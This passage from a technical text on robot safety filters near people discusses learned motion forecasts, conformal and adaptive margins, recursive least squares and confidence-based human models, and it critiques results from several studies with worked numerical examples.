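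Freedman's inequality requires bounded errors, so it does not apply to Gaussian ones. Human acceleration is bounded, since nobody can accelerate at 50 m/s². A designer who knows both a limit on human acceleration and its typical variation could use the limit to meet this requirement and the variation to keep the margin small.

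## Learned motion forecasts and margins calibrated from data

The Gaussian filters described so far rely on formulas for human motion and on noise settings that a designer chose by hand. A neural network can instead learn to forecast motion from recordings of people, so the designer needs no formula for how people walk or reach. However, the designer does need to know how large the network's errors can be.

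A learned forecast enters the safety constraint in the same place as any other human model. In the corridor, with a gap of 1 m, a closing speed of 0.8 m/s and k = 1, the command had to satisfy u ≤ −1.7 + a_H. If the network predicts that the person will slow down at 0.5 m/s², then a_H = 0.5 and the robot only has to brake at 1.2 m/s². A margin m for forecasting errors changes the constraint to u ≤ −1.7 + a_H − m, so with m = 0.4 the robot has to brake at 1.6 m/s². This is barely less than the 1.7 m/s² required under the constant-velocity assumption, so a forecast helps little unless its errors are small. Many networks predict positions over the next second or more rather than current acceleration, so the filter can compute φ at those positions and react before the person comes close.

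The designer can set the margin from the variance of each forecast, if the network outputs one, or from forecast errors measured on recordings not used for training.

### A network that reports its own variance

Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, forecast the movement of a worker's hand near a six-joint JAKA arm. An infrared sensor on the desk tracks the palm. An LSTM, a network that carries information from one time step to the next, makes the forecast. Its encoder compresses the recent palm positions into a list of numbers, and its decoder predicts one step at a time, using each predicted position as the input for the next. For every step, the decoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each of the three coordinates.

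The main part of the training loss, for a true position p, is

½ log σ² + (p − μ)²/(2σ²).

The second term grows when the network predicts too small a variance, and the first grows when it predicts too large a variance. When errors are typically 4 cm, the loss is about 1.9 for a predicted σ of 4 cm, 2.8 for 16 cm and 8 for 1 cm (with lengths in centimetres). Training therefore penalizes a variance that is too small more heavily than one that is too large.

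The training data contain more than 33,000 one-second sequences. At a horizon of 1 s, the predicted position was off by 7.3 cm on average, compared with 18.9 cm for a simple linear method. Busellato and colleagues also checked the variances by counting how often the true position fell inside the predicted interval. Coverage at 1 s was 90.7% for the nominal 90% interval, 94.3% for the 95% interval and 97.6% for the 99% interval. The widest interval missed 2.4% of positions instead of 1%, and a safety filter's reliability depends on these rare, large errors.

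These figures cover hand movements with a mean speed of only 0.17 m/s. Good overall coverage can hide poor coverage of fast movements, which leave the robot the least time to react. Busellato and colleagues describe the variance as epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from lack of knowledge. However, the loss only trains the variance to match the network's errors on movements in the dataset, so the variance may not rise when a worker makes an unfamiliar movement.

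### The margin, its cap and the slack

The energy function at a future time τ is

φ(τ) = d_min + m(τ) − d(τ),

where d is the distance between the robot's last link and the palm. The margin m is w times the forecast's uncertainty along the line between them, since errors in that direction change the distance most. The weight w (γ in the paper) is set by the designer. The formula as printed averages the standard deviations of the three coordinates, which gives too small a value when they differ. For a line halfway between two axes with standard deviations of 2 and 8 cm, it gives 5 cm instead of 5.8 cm.

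Busellato and colleagues cap the margin at d_min, in case the network overestimates its variance. Suppose d_min is 20 cm and w is 5. A standard deviation of 2 cm gives a margin of 10 cm, and one of 4 cm gives 20 cm, which reaches the cap. If the standard deviation is 10 cm, the margin is still 20 cm and covers only two standard deviations. If it is 20 cm, the margin covers one, and in about 16% of cases the hand comes closer than the margin allows for. The cap applies whether the variance is overestimated or the hand really is unpredictable, so it reduces protection when the forecast is least reliable.

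The filter applies one constraint to the current hand position, with no margin, and another to the forecast. Each has its own slack variable. The penalty weight is fixed at 100 for the current position, and for the forecast it is

100 − w·m/d_min.

This is meant to let the robot relax the predictive constraint when the forecast is uncertain. But m never exceeds d_min, so with w = 5 the weight falls only from 100 to 95. In the earlier corridor example of slack, that would raise the remaining violation from about 0.0045 to 0.0047.

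### Trials with a wooden hand and an operator

To make the first test repeatable, Busellato and colleagues mounted a wooden hand on a second robot arm. The hand made sudden upward movements at up to 1.0 m/s while the JAKA arm swept back and forth above it. They ran each controller five times. In a later test, an operator made similar movements with one hand while the robot delivered an object to the other. They ran each controller three times in that test. The table shows the number of instances in which the robot was more than 10 mm past the safety boundary.

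| Controller | Violations, wooden hand | Average depth | Violations, operator | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 43.0 | 2.8 cm | 94.3 | 2.3 cm |
| Predictive barrier function | 13.3 | 1.9 cm | 34.3 | 3.6 cm |
| New method, w = 0 | 7.0 | 2.0 cm | Not tested | Not tested |
| New method, constant penalty | 0.8 | 0.2 cm | Not tested | Not tested |
| New method, w = 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 cm | 2.0 | 1.2 cm |

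Runs with the operator took 5.34 s on average under the new method, less than the 5.84 s under the ordinary barrier function and the 5.65 s under the predictive one.

The uncertainty margin accounts for the drop from 7.0 violations per run to below 1. The changing penalty made no clear difference, as expected from its small range. The averages of 0.2 and 0.8 violations per run amount to one and four violations in five runs. Busellato and colleagues chose w = 5, the largest value they tried, from the same kind of trial. They did not test a filter with a larger constant d_min, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from adapting the margin and how much from having a margin at all.

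The operator trials involved one person following instructions. The average of 2 violations, with a standard deviation of 3.5, would result if one of three runs had six violations and the other two had none.

The method keeps little of a formal guarantee. The slack variables let the robot break both constraints, even the one for the hand's current position. The cap limits the margin however large the forecast error is, and there is no proof that the network's variance is large enough. The trials show that the method can greatly reduce violations, but they do not show how often violations will occur with other workers.

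### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns measured errors into a margin without assuming that they follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. Suppose a designer measures the network's error in each of 99 recorded encounters that were not used in training. If a hundredth encounter is the same kind of event as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 measured errors, and the designer can use that value as the margin.

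For n recorded encounters and an accepted failure probability δ, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, no finite margin gives the guarantee. A 99.7% guarantee requires at least 333 encounters. A failure probability of 0.00004, which the Gaussian filter needed at each step to reach 99% over 250 steps, requires 24,999.

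The designer decides what counts as one error. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest error during an encounter. The guarantee then covers the whole encounter, so the designer does not have to multiply probabilities over hundreds of steps.

The 95% coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 encounters that the designer might have recorded. About one set in a hundred would give a margin so small that it covers less than 89% of future encounters. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, therefore use a stricter version, which guarantees with a chosen confidence, such as 99%, that the margin computed from the recorded set reaches a minimum coverage.

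The 95% is also an average over situations. If 4% of encounters involve someone carrying a large box, the margin could be too small in every one of them and still meet the target.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control limits the average amount by which the error exceeds the margin. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, the 2026 paper that forecasts pedestrians with a diffusion model, applies it to the safety constraint itself. In the notation used here, its constraint is φ̇ ≤ −φ − η, where η allows for sampling. The room left in the constraint is

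B = −φ − η − φ̇,

and the command meets the constraint if B ≥ 0. The robot can only calculate a predicted value, B̂, because φ̇ depends on how the person moves. The margin λ has to cover the difference between them. (In this section λ is a margin and α a level of risk, as in the paper, and not the constants of the proportional rule.)

For each recorded case i, let the loss be

L_i(λ) = max(0, |B_i − B̂_i| − λ),

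the amount by which the error exceeds the margin. Raising λ never increases the loss, and we assume that no loss exceeds some limit M.

Imagine that the designer already knew the error in the next case. They could choose the smallest λ for which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The next case is no different from the rest, so its expected loss would also be at most α. Since the designer does not know that error, they use the largest possible loss in its place and require

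(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + M)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The λ obtained this way is at least as large as the one based on full knowledge, so the expected loss is still at most α.

Suppose that 89 of 99 recorded errors are 0.2 or less, the other ten are 0.5, and M is 2. For α = 0.05, the losses can total at most 3, so λ = 0.2 is enough because only the ten large errors exceed the margin, by 0.3 each. The average loss meets its target, but the error exceeds λ in about 10% of cases. Conformal prediction with a 95% target would give a margin of 0.5.

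The paper's cases are successive time steps of simulated encounters. Each step depends on the one before, so they are not interchangeable in the way that the proof requires. The paper therefore uses a weighted version that gives later data more influence:

(Σ w_iL_i(λ) + M)/(Σ w_i + 1) ≤ α, where w_i = ρ^(n+1−i) and 0 < ρ < 1.

The expected loss is then at most α + β, where the drift term β measures how much the distribution of the new case differs from that of the recorded cases.

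To get from an average loss to a probability, the paper uses Markov's inequality. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most α + β exceeds (α + β)/γ with probability at most γ. The theorem therefore adds an extra term to the margin,

ε = (α + β)/γ.

If the command satisfies B̂ ≥ λ + ε, the state is still safe after the next time step with probability at least 1 − γ.

The proof makes several assumptions:

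- The robot starts the step in the safe set, and some command satisfies the tightened constraint.
- The dynamics and φ have known limits on how quickly they vary.
- The robot and the people keep their inputs constant during each step.
- The prediction error has a finite bound.

The extra term can be large. In the example with ten large errors, a 95% guarantee with β = 0 needs ε = 1, so the total margin is 1.2. Choosing the smallest possible α reduces the margin to 0.9, still well above the 0.5 from conformal prediction.

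### The simulated crowd

During operation, a small LSTM estimates λ from inputs such as the current distance to the person and the predicted B̂. The paper compares this "online" version with a fixed λ, an ordinary barrier function that ignores uncertainty about people, and a planner that samples many command sequences. The table gives the results as shares of 500 simulated runs in a crowd.

| Controller | Collisions | Constraint violations | Goals reached |
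|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Online margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
| Sampling planner | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |

The online margin prevented most of the collisions and still let the robot reach its goal in most runs. The fixed margin had slightly fewer constraint violations but more than three times as many collisions, possibly because a robot that cannot get through the crowd stays in it longer.

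In a simpler test, one person walked straight toward the robot and passed on the left or right at random. With the fixed margin, the robot had no collisions in 100 runs but reached its goal in only 14. With the online margin, it reached its goal in 78 runs and collided in two.

### From the theorem to the simulated robot

The results support adjusting the margin to the situation, but the theorem does not cover the controller that produced them. The theorem requires B̂ ≥ λ + ε, while the algorithm's filter requires only B̂ ≥ λ. Without ε, only the average excess error is bounded, and the example above shows that the error can still exceed λ in 10% of cases.

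The paper sets α = 0.01 and relates this to "γ = 0.99", with the aim of 99% safety. In the theorem, however, γ is the probability of failure, so γ = 0.99 guarantees safety with a probability of only 1%. A 99% guarantee needs γ = 0.01, which gives

ε = (0.01 + β)/0.01 = 1 + 100β.

Even with β = 0, this would make the robot much more cautious. The energy function in the experiments is φ = R² − d², with R = 1 m. If we leave out λ and η, the constraint limits the closing speed to 0.75 m/s at a distance of 2 m. With ε = 1, that limit falls to 0.5 m/s, and the minimum distance between a stationary robot and a person standing still rises from 1 m to 1.41 m.

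β is difficult to estimate, so the paper does not compute it but argues that it is probably small when conditions change gradually. However, a 99% guarantee multiplies β by 100, so a β of only 0.01 would double ε from 1 to 2 and lower the closing speed limit at 2 m to 0.25 m/s.

The energy function has a separate problem in the head-on test. The robot's commands are steering and acceleration, but φ as printed contains only positions, so the commands have no effect on φ̇. The plain distance rule has the same problem in the corridor.

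The calibration data also come from simulated encounters generated by the learned human model, so the recorded errors measure how much the model's samples vary, not how much they differ from real people's motion. The model was trained on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present, and people may give a robot more or less room than they give each other.

The guarantee also applies to each step, while the results count whole runs, which makes the two hard to compare. The head-on encounters last 80 steps. If the crowd runs were equally long and the steps independent, a robot that met a 99% target at every step could violate the constraint in 55% of runs, close to the observed 53.2%. According to *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, the robot does not quite meet its 99% target because the network's estimate of λ is imperfect.

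### When the robot changes how people move

The ranking argument behind conformal prediction requires the recorded encounters and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent encounters from the same distribution are exchangeable, but this condition fails if people's behaviour changes between encounters, because the later errors may be systematically larger.

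A safety margin can itself cause such a change. Suppose the corridor robot drives at 1 m/s while the designer records how people respond, and most people stop and let it pass. If the network has learned to predict this, its errors are small. The designer then adds the margin, and the robot brakes earlier. People notice that it gives way and start walking in front of it, which the network does not predict. The margin was calibrated on people's earlier behavior, so it may now be too small. Binny and Dixit call this "endogenous distribution shift".

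The table compares margins calibrated once with margins recalibrated for the robot's new behaviour. All results come from simulations, and the papers define a miss differently, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

| Simulation | Misses allowed | Calibrated once | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot among ten people | 25% | 15% | 7% |
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 12.4% |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 11.0% |
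| Car and pedestrian | 10% | Nearly all | About 10% |

The first row comes from *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The paper's one-time calibration used a simulated crowd without a robot. Before each move, its new method simulates how people would react to the robot's current plan, recalculates the margin from those reactions and plans again. Both versions stayed within the limit, and both reached the goal without a collision in at least 98% of runs, so the shift did little harm here. The calibration simulator also moved people by the same rule as the test, an advantage that a robot among real people would not have.

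In Binny and Dixit's results, the margin calibrated only once was too large with two vehicles and far too small with three. The large margin sometimes made the two vehicles block each other, and 90.5% of runs succeeded, compared with 96.5% after recalibration.

Their method alternates between running the robot with the current margin and recalibrating on the new data until the margin stops changing. The guarantee applies only once this happens, and they prove that it will if each change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next one. In the test with three vehicles, the margins had not settled after four rounds and began to change again when the process continued. Retraining the forecaster in every round worked better and reduced the misses to 7.1%.

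### A guarantee for every update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim to keep the robot safe during the updates as well. They assume a limit S on how strongly people react, so that changing the robot's commands by a given amount moves a person's path by at most S times as much. If q is the margin measured under the old behaviour, a safe margin for the new behaviour is

r_new = q + S × (change in the robot's commands).

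The change in commands itself depends on r_new. They therefore also assume that the commands vary by a limited amount when the margin changes, which gives the condition r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r_old|. The factor κ combines the two limits and has to be below 1. When the measured margin is smaller than the old one, the smallest solution is

r_new = (q + κr_old)/(1 + κ).

In a simulation with six quadcopters, the starting margin was 8 m and κ was 0.6. The first measurement gave q = 1.31 m, but the robot reduced its margin only to 3.82 m. After five updates, the margin was about 1 m.

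In the simulation with a car and a pedestrian, this rule kept coverage at the 90% target throughout. Recalibrating without the extra term failed almost completely in the early rounds and recovered once the margin had settled. The forecaster was deliberately designed to ignore the pedestrian's reaction to the car, so the margin had to account for that entire reaction.

The assumption about S is doubtful for people. A slight change in the robot's speed can change whether someone at a crossing goes first or waits, which shifts their path by metres. S would then have to be very large, and κ would exceed 1. The car and pedestrian study also used 1,000 simulated encounters per update, and it would be hard to collect that many with real people each time the robot's behaviour changes.

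Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same principle for teams of robots that carry loads or fly in formation. Their guarantee allows a chosen number of robots in each mission to exceed their error limits. It also requires a bound on how strongly the errors respond to a change in the margins. The designer can derive this bound from the robots' known controllers, but no comparable description exists for a pedestrian.

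### Margins that adjust during operation

Adaptive conformal methods do not require exchangeable data. After every forecast, the robot checks whether the person stayed within the margin. It raises the margin after a miss and lowers it slightly otherwise. In the simplest version, the margin q changes by

q_next = q + g(miss − δ),

where miss is 1 or 0, δ is the target miss rate and g is the step size. With g = 10 cm and δ = 5%, a miss adds 9.5 cm and a correct forecast subtracts 0.5 cm. Adding up these changes over T steps gives

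average miss rate − δ = (q_end − q_start)/(gT).

If the margin stays within a fixed range, the right-hand side approaches zero as T grows, however people move.

The result holds only on average over time. A robot could make good forecasts for ten minutes in a nearly empty corridor and then miss at every step for 30 seconds as a group walks past. Its overall miss rate would be 4.8%, within the 5% target, even though the margin failed when it was needed most. Huang and colleagues also object that the robot may need to interact for a long time before the average comes close to its target.

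*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses an adaptive margin for a robot walking through crowds. The margin includes a term that grows with the accumulated number of excess misses and makes the margin infinite if there are too many. The planner first looks for a path with soft constraints, so it always finds one. A separate check then tests the path against the margins. If the path fails, the robot tries a set of slower or turning manoeuvres, and if none passes, it brakes.

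Their theorem limits the share of steps in which the robot is too close to someone to

δ + r_T + the share of steps with an undetected person or no verified manoeuvre.

The term r_T shrinks to zero slowly. If the constant that controls the accumulated term is 1, r_T is still about 17% after 10,000 steps. A smaller constant lowers r_T but makes the margin jump to infinity sooner. The last term is likely to grow in a dense crowd, where the robot may often find no manoeuvre that passes the check. Guo and colleagues report collisions and travel times, but not how often the robot failed to find such a manoeuvre.

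In simulations with 4 to 12 pedestrians and ten runs per setting, the robot reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. A separate comparison used forecasts made less accurate by changed conditions. An older adaptive method, which adjusts the accepted failure probability instead of the margin, repeatedly produced infinite margins, and its robot reached the goal in two of ten runs. With the new margins, the robot reached the goal in all ten runs but came too close to a pedestrian in two, compared with one for the older method. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot near people. They note that the calibration covers forecast errors but not errors in sensing where people are.

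## Updating the human model during the interaction

An adaptive conformal margin grows after a bad forecast, but the forecasting model stays the same. A robot can also correct the model by comparing the person's motion with its prediction at each observation and adjusting the model's parameters. In 2015, *Safe Exploration* had the robot estimate its uncertainty during the interaction and pass the estimate to the safety filter.

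### Recursive least squares

The usual method is recursive least squares (RLS). It finds the parameters that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors over all past observations. The program doesn't have to store those observations, because it only needs the latest estimate and its covariance.

Suppose the robot in the corridor assumes that the person accelerates away from it at a_H = γ/d² but does not know γ. Let r = 1/d², and let γ̂ be the robot's estimate of γ and P the variance of that estimate. The person's acceleration also varies naturally, with standard deviation σ. After each observation, the program takes these steps:

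1. It predicts the acceleration γ̂r.
2. It measures the actual acceleration and computes the error e = a_H − γ̂r.
3. It computes the gain K = rP/(r²P + σ²) and changes the estimate to γ̂ + Ke.
4. It reduces the variance to (1 − Kr)P.
5. It passes the standard deviation of the next forecast, s = √(r²P + σ²), to the filter, which adds the 3σ margin.

In the usual corridor state, the gap is 1 m, the closing speed is 0.8 m/s and k = 1. The robot starts with γ̂ = 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.2 m/s². The margin alone is 3.06 m/s², so no command satisfies the constraint. If the robot observes the person slowing down at 0.5 m/s², γ̂ rises to 0.48, the margin falls to 0.84 m/s², and the robot has to brake at 2.06 m/s². After ten such observations, it has to brake at 1.83 m/s².

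Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Human Motion Prediction using Semi-adaptable Neural Networks*, applied RLS to recordings of a person's wrist during a desktop computer assembly shared with a robot. They trained a small neural network in advance and updated only its last layer during operation. The output is linear in that layer's 369 weights, as RLS requires. From positions measured about 20 times a second, the method predicted the wrist's motion over the next 0.15 s and computed an ellipsoid meant to contain the wrist with 95% probability. The ellipsoids usually contained the true position, but the forecast sometimes failed when the wrist suddenly moved fast.

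### When the covariance shrinks but the error does not

The error e appears in step 3 but not in step 4. The variance therefore shrinks by the same amount whether the prediction was perfect or badly wrong. It measures how much data the robot has collected, and it reflects the real error only if the model has the right form and γ stays constant.

Suppose the robot has observed a person 100 times at a distance of 1 m, and the person has always backed away with γ = 1. The person then starts reading a message on their phone and stops reacting, so γ drops to zero. The robot now has to brake at 1.7 m/s² to satisfy the constraint. The table shows the braking that the filter requires at the same gap and closing speed, including the 3σ margin. The last column uses a forgetting factor of 0.9, which reduces the weight of every old observation by 10% at each step.

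| Observations since the change | Plain RLS | RLS with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 m/s² | 1.33 m/s² |
| 5 | 1.35 m/s² | 1.74 m/s² |
| 10 | 1.39 m/s² | 1.98 m/s² |
| 67 | 1.70 m/s² | 2.33 m/s² |

At 20 observations a second, a robot using plain RLS takes more than three seconds to reach the required braking, but a 1 m gap closes in 1.25 s at 0.8 m/s. Meanwhile, the program computes a standard deviation of only 0.02 for γ̂, although the estimate is off by almost 1. With forgetting, the robot brakes hard enough after a quarter of a second.

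*A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (Shin and Lee, 2020) addresses estimator windup, a drawback of forgetting old observations. When new observations contain no information about a parameter, the program still discards the old information, so the variance grows without limit and the estimate becomes very sensitive to noise. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, 50 uninformative observations multiply the variance by 194. Shin and Lee add a small constant amount of information at every step, which puts a ceiling on the variance. They tested the method on simulated aircraft motion. Near people, the ceiling needs to be chosen carefully, because a robot's model of a person should be uncertain when the robot has not seen that person react for a long time.

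Cheng and colleagues used a forgetting factor of 0.998, so an observation loses half its weight after about 17 seconds. They also added a term to the covariance to account for changes in the person's behaviour. The true rate of change is unknown, so they approximated it by the average recent change in the estimates. This term can only grow after the estimates start changing, which is too late for the first moments of a sudden change in behaviour.

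A model of the wrong form causes errors that more data cannot remove. Suppose the person backs away with γ = 1 half the time and ignores the robot the other half. The RLS estimate settles at 0.5, and its estimated uncertainty keeps shrinking. When the person ignores the robot, the 3σ margin is too small in 31% of steps, instead of the intended 0.13%.

### What the robot can learn from a distance

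RLS can estimate a parameter only if the observations depend on it. Data are persistently exciting if they keep providing information about every parameter. Otherwise, as *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) explains, new data provide information about only some directions in parameter space.

*Human Sensorimotor Model Adaptation to Account for Robot Accuracy and Speed Augmentation* (2026) shows how easily this happens with a real person. One participant moved to targets with a robot, 15 times with speed assistance and 15 times without. The study used RLS to fit Fitts' law, which predicts the duration of a movement as a + b × difficulty. Assistance reduced the predicted duration for a typical target from 1.30 s to 0.70 s, so the robot's behaviour greatly changed the model of the person. But the difficulty only ranged from 2.31 to 2.57 bits. Raising b by 0.1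 and lowering a by 0.247 would change the predictions in that range by at most 0.016 s, so the data can hardly determine a and b separately. For a target of 4 bits, the same change in parameters would change the prediction by about 0.15 s.

The parameters that describe how people react to the robot are the hardest to learn. In the corridor, the information in one observation of γ is proportional to r² = 1/d⁴. To reduce the standard deviation of γ̂ to 0.1, the robot needs four observations at 1 m, 64 at 2 m or 324 at 3 m. A safety filter makes the most informative observations rarer by keeping the robot away from people.

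Pandya and Liu studied this conflict in simulation. Their robot updated its human model with RLS and used the covariance to set the 3σ margin in the safe exploration algorithm. They distinguished uncertainty about how the person moves from uncertainty about how the person reacts to the robot. A robot can learn how someone walks to a goal by watching from a distance, but it has to come close to learn how they react to it.

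The table compares three ways for a robot to choose where to go. A risk-seeking robot prefers states in which its forecast is uncertain, a risk-averse robot avoids them, and a neutral robot ignores the uncertainty. For each, the table shows how often the safety filter had to change the robot's command when the uncertainty was about the person's reactions.

| Behaviour | Filter interventions per 100 steps |
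|---|---|
| Risk-seeking | 19.7 |
| Neutral | 6.3 |
| Risk-averse | 0.9 |

An intervention means that the planner's command would have broken the constraint, but it is not itself a safety violation. The risk-seeking robot's filter intervened in about one in five steps, and the robot operated mostly where there was the least evidence that its covariance was right.

The filter could also make the learned model worse, because it stopped the robot from approaching and observing the person's reaction. This happened when γ, the constant that sets the robot's influence on the person, was 30, but not when it was 70. The influence falls with the square of the distance (γ/d²), so a person with γ = 70 reacts about as strongly at 1.5 m as a person with γ = 30 does at 1 m, and the robot can learn from further away.

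All the people in these experiments were simulated. A real person may not react until the robot is close, and the filter could keep the robot too far away to ever trigger that reaction. Without any observed reactions, the robot's model might also come to predict that people ignore the robot. That error makes the filter more cautious, which slows the robot but does not reduce safety.

### Confidence in the model

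When the person on the phone stops reacting, the first prediction error is already five standard deviations, so the robot has strong evidence that its model is wrong long before RLS corrects it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends monitoring prediction errors for this reason.

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) turned this evidence into a running measure of confidence. They use the noisily rational model, in which β sets how reliably people pick good actions. They treat β as a measure of how well the model explains what the person is doing, rather than as a trait of the person. For example, a person who walks around a coffee spill is acting rationally, but looks irrational to a robot that has not detected the spill.

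The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule after every observed action. Between updates it moves the probabilities slightly toward each other, so that old evidence counts less. The forecast averages over all the values, so it widens when low values become more likely.

Suppose β can only be 10 or 0.05, and the person can step toward the goal or in one of three other directions, each worse by 1. The probability of a step in a particular wrong direction is about 0.005% if β = 10 and about 25% if β = 0.05. If the robot initially assigns 99% probability to β = 10, one such step raises the probability of β = 0.05 to 98%. The person must then take three steps toward the goal before the two values are about equally likely. The robot therefore loses confidence much faster than it regains it, which is safer than the reverse.

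To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same space. They compared the changing β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions performed about equally well.
- When people walked around a spill that was missing from the robot's map, the changing β almost always kept a safe distance. Both fixed values let the quadcopter come closer, and it also took longer to arrive.
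- When people walked to an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the changing β saved several seconds.

They also flew a small real quadcopter around a person. In the replayed tests, however, nobody could react to the robot, and the method assumes that people don't react to it.

The low-confidence robot came closer to people, possibly because a low β describes someone who picks a new direction at random at every step, and such a person does not get far. If the person takes ten 10 cm steps in one second, the forecast gives less than a 1% chance that they end up more than 0.7 m away. Someone walking steadily toward an unlisted goal would be 1 m away. A low β is therefore less cautious than a worst-case bound, even though it makes all actions about equally likely at each step.

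The planner accepts a collision probability of 1%, but it estimates this probability by taking the highest risk at any one moment as the risk of the whole path. If the risk were 0.9% at each of 20 moments and these risks were independent, the probability of a collision along the path would be about 17%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic. They argue that the robot can replan as the risk grows, but replanning helps only while a safe plan still exists.

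### Switching to a worst-case bound

Later methods use the confidence estimate to decide which human motions the robot must guard against. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies this to automated cars. The car estimates both its confidence and the other driver's role. A follower makes room for the car, while a leader expects the car to make room.

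The car discards every human motion whose probability is below 0.001 and finds the largest and smallest accelerations and turning rates among the rest. It then looks up the set of unsafe states for those limits, a set that Tian and colleagues computed beforehand with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The limits are narrow and the unsafe set is small when the other driver behaves as predicted, but as confidence in the predictions drops, the limits widen until the car guards against everything the driver could physically do.

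The table gives the rate at which the safety controller overrode the planner in a simulated roundabout, averaged over 20 encounters per row.

| Simulated driver | Full worst-case set | Set adjusted by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Follows the model with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Ignores the model | 42.1 | 41.7 |

There were no collisions in these tests. When Tian and colleagues removed only the confidence estimate, the car collided with the driver who ignored the model in 25% of encounters. This is good evidence that the estimate matters, but zero collisions in 20 encounters is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level.

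The method was also run on 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. Its unsafe sets were much smaller than the worst-case sets, and the drivers entered them less often than they entered the worst-case sets. They still entered them sometimes, so people accept situations that even the adjusted filter would prevent.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) does a similar computation in the other direction, finding the states the person could reach at each level of confidence. A learned function stores these sets, so the robot can look up a new one whenever its confidence changes. By contrast, in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025), the designer sets how far the person may depart from the model. A low setting makes the robot efficient if people follow the model, while a high one makes it cautious around everyone.

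Switching to a worst-case bound restores the worst-case guarantee only if the robot is still inside the worst-case safe set. In the earlier corridor example, where a person standing 1 m from the robot steps toward it, the robot is already 30 cm too close even if it notices the step at once and switches correctly. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* similarly warns that a backup controller is useful only under the conditions for which it has been verified.

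A designer therefore has to choose whether the robot may leave the worst-case safe set when its confidence is high. If it may, the robot works faster, but its safety then depends on the person not making a sudden, unmodelled movement. If it must always stay in the set, the learned model can help the planner pick better routes but cannot relax the filter.

Detection also takes time. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay with two simulated robot arms at a shared table. One arm stood in for the partner and changed its behaviour once per episode, for example from helping to blocking. After the change, the arms came within 10 cm of each other an average of 2.34 times per episode without detection and 1.11 times with it.

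The best detector without extra information caught 86% of changes within three control steps (150 ms), and the worst caught 30%. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the gap shrinks by 30 cm in 150 ms. However, the slower detectors had only slightly more close encounters than the faster ones, with averages ranging from 0.99 to 1.29. Naik and colleagues report that every method detected all changes within five steps, which conflicts with their figure of six steps for the slowest quarter of one method's detections. A human partner would probably change behaviour less abruptly than the simulated arm.

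A lower detection threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. If errors are Gaussian and the robot makes 20 observations a second, a threshold of three standard deviations causes a false alarm about every 19 seconds, and a threshold of five causes about one a day. The robot also needs a suitable response to an alarm. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the robot halts and asks for human help when its filter becomes unreliable. Halting suits an arm at a table better than a robot in the path of someone walking.

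### People learn the robot's habits

The person also learns about the robot during the interaction. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested how this affects a fixed human model. In a driving simulation, 45 people online and ten in person met an automated car 36 times on highways, at intersections and at roundabouts. The car tried to slow them down, for example by merging in front of them, and its model predicted that they would yield.

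At first, many people yielded. By the last encounters, the online participants passed the car significantly more often on highways and at intersections, and the drivers in the simulator covered more distance in all three settings. The drivers had practised without the automated car until they scored like experts, so the change probably came from learning what the car would do rather than from better driving skill. A filter whose model predicted they would yield would have become less safe with every encounter, although the model had been accurate at the start. Participants only lost points for a collision, however, so they may have been bolder than on a real road.

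Sagheb and colleagues ran two further studies, with 11 people near a drone and 20 in a driving simulator, in which the robot had a model of how people's strategies change over time. With this model, the robot influenced people more consistently over more than 25 interactions than it did with earlier methods. Updating between encounters can also reduce interference. In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), 32 people completed seven rounds of a painting task with each of four systems. They felt that the robot got in their way significantly less when it adapted to where they moved.

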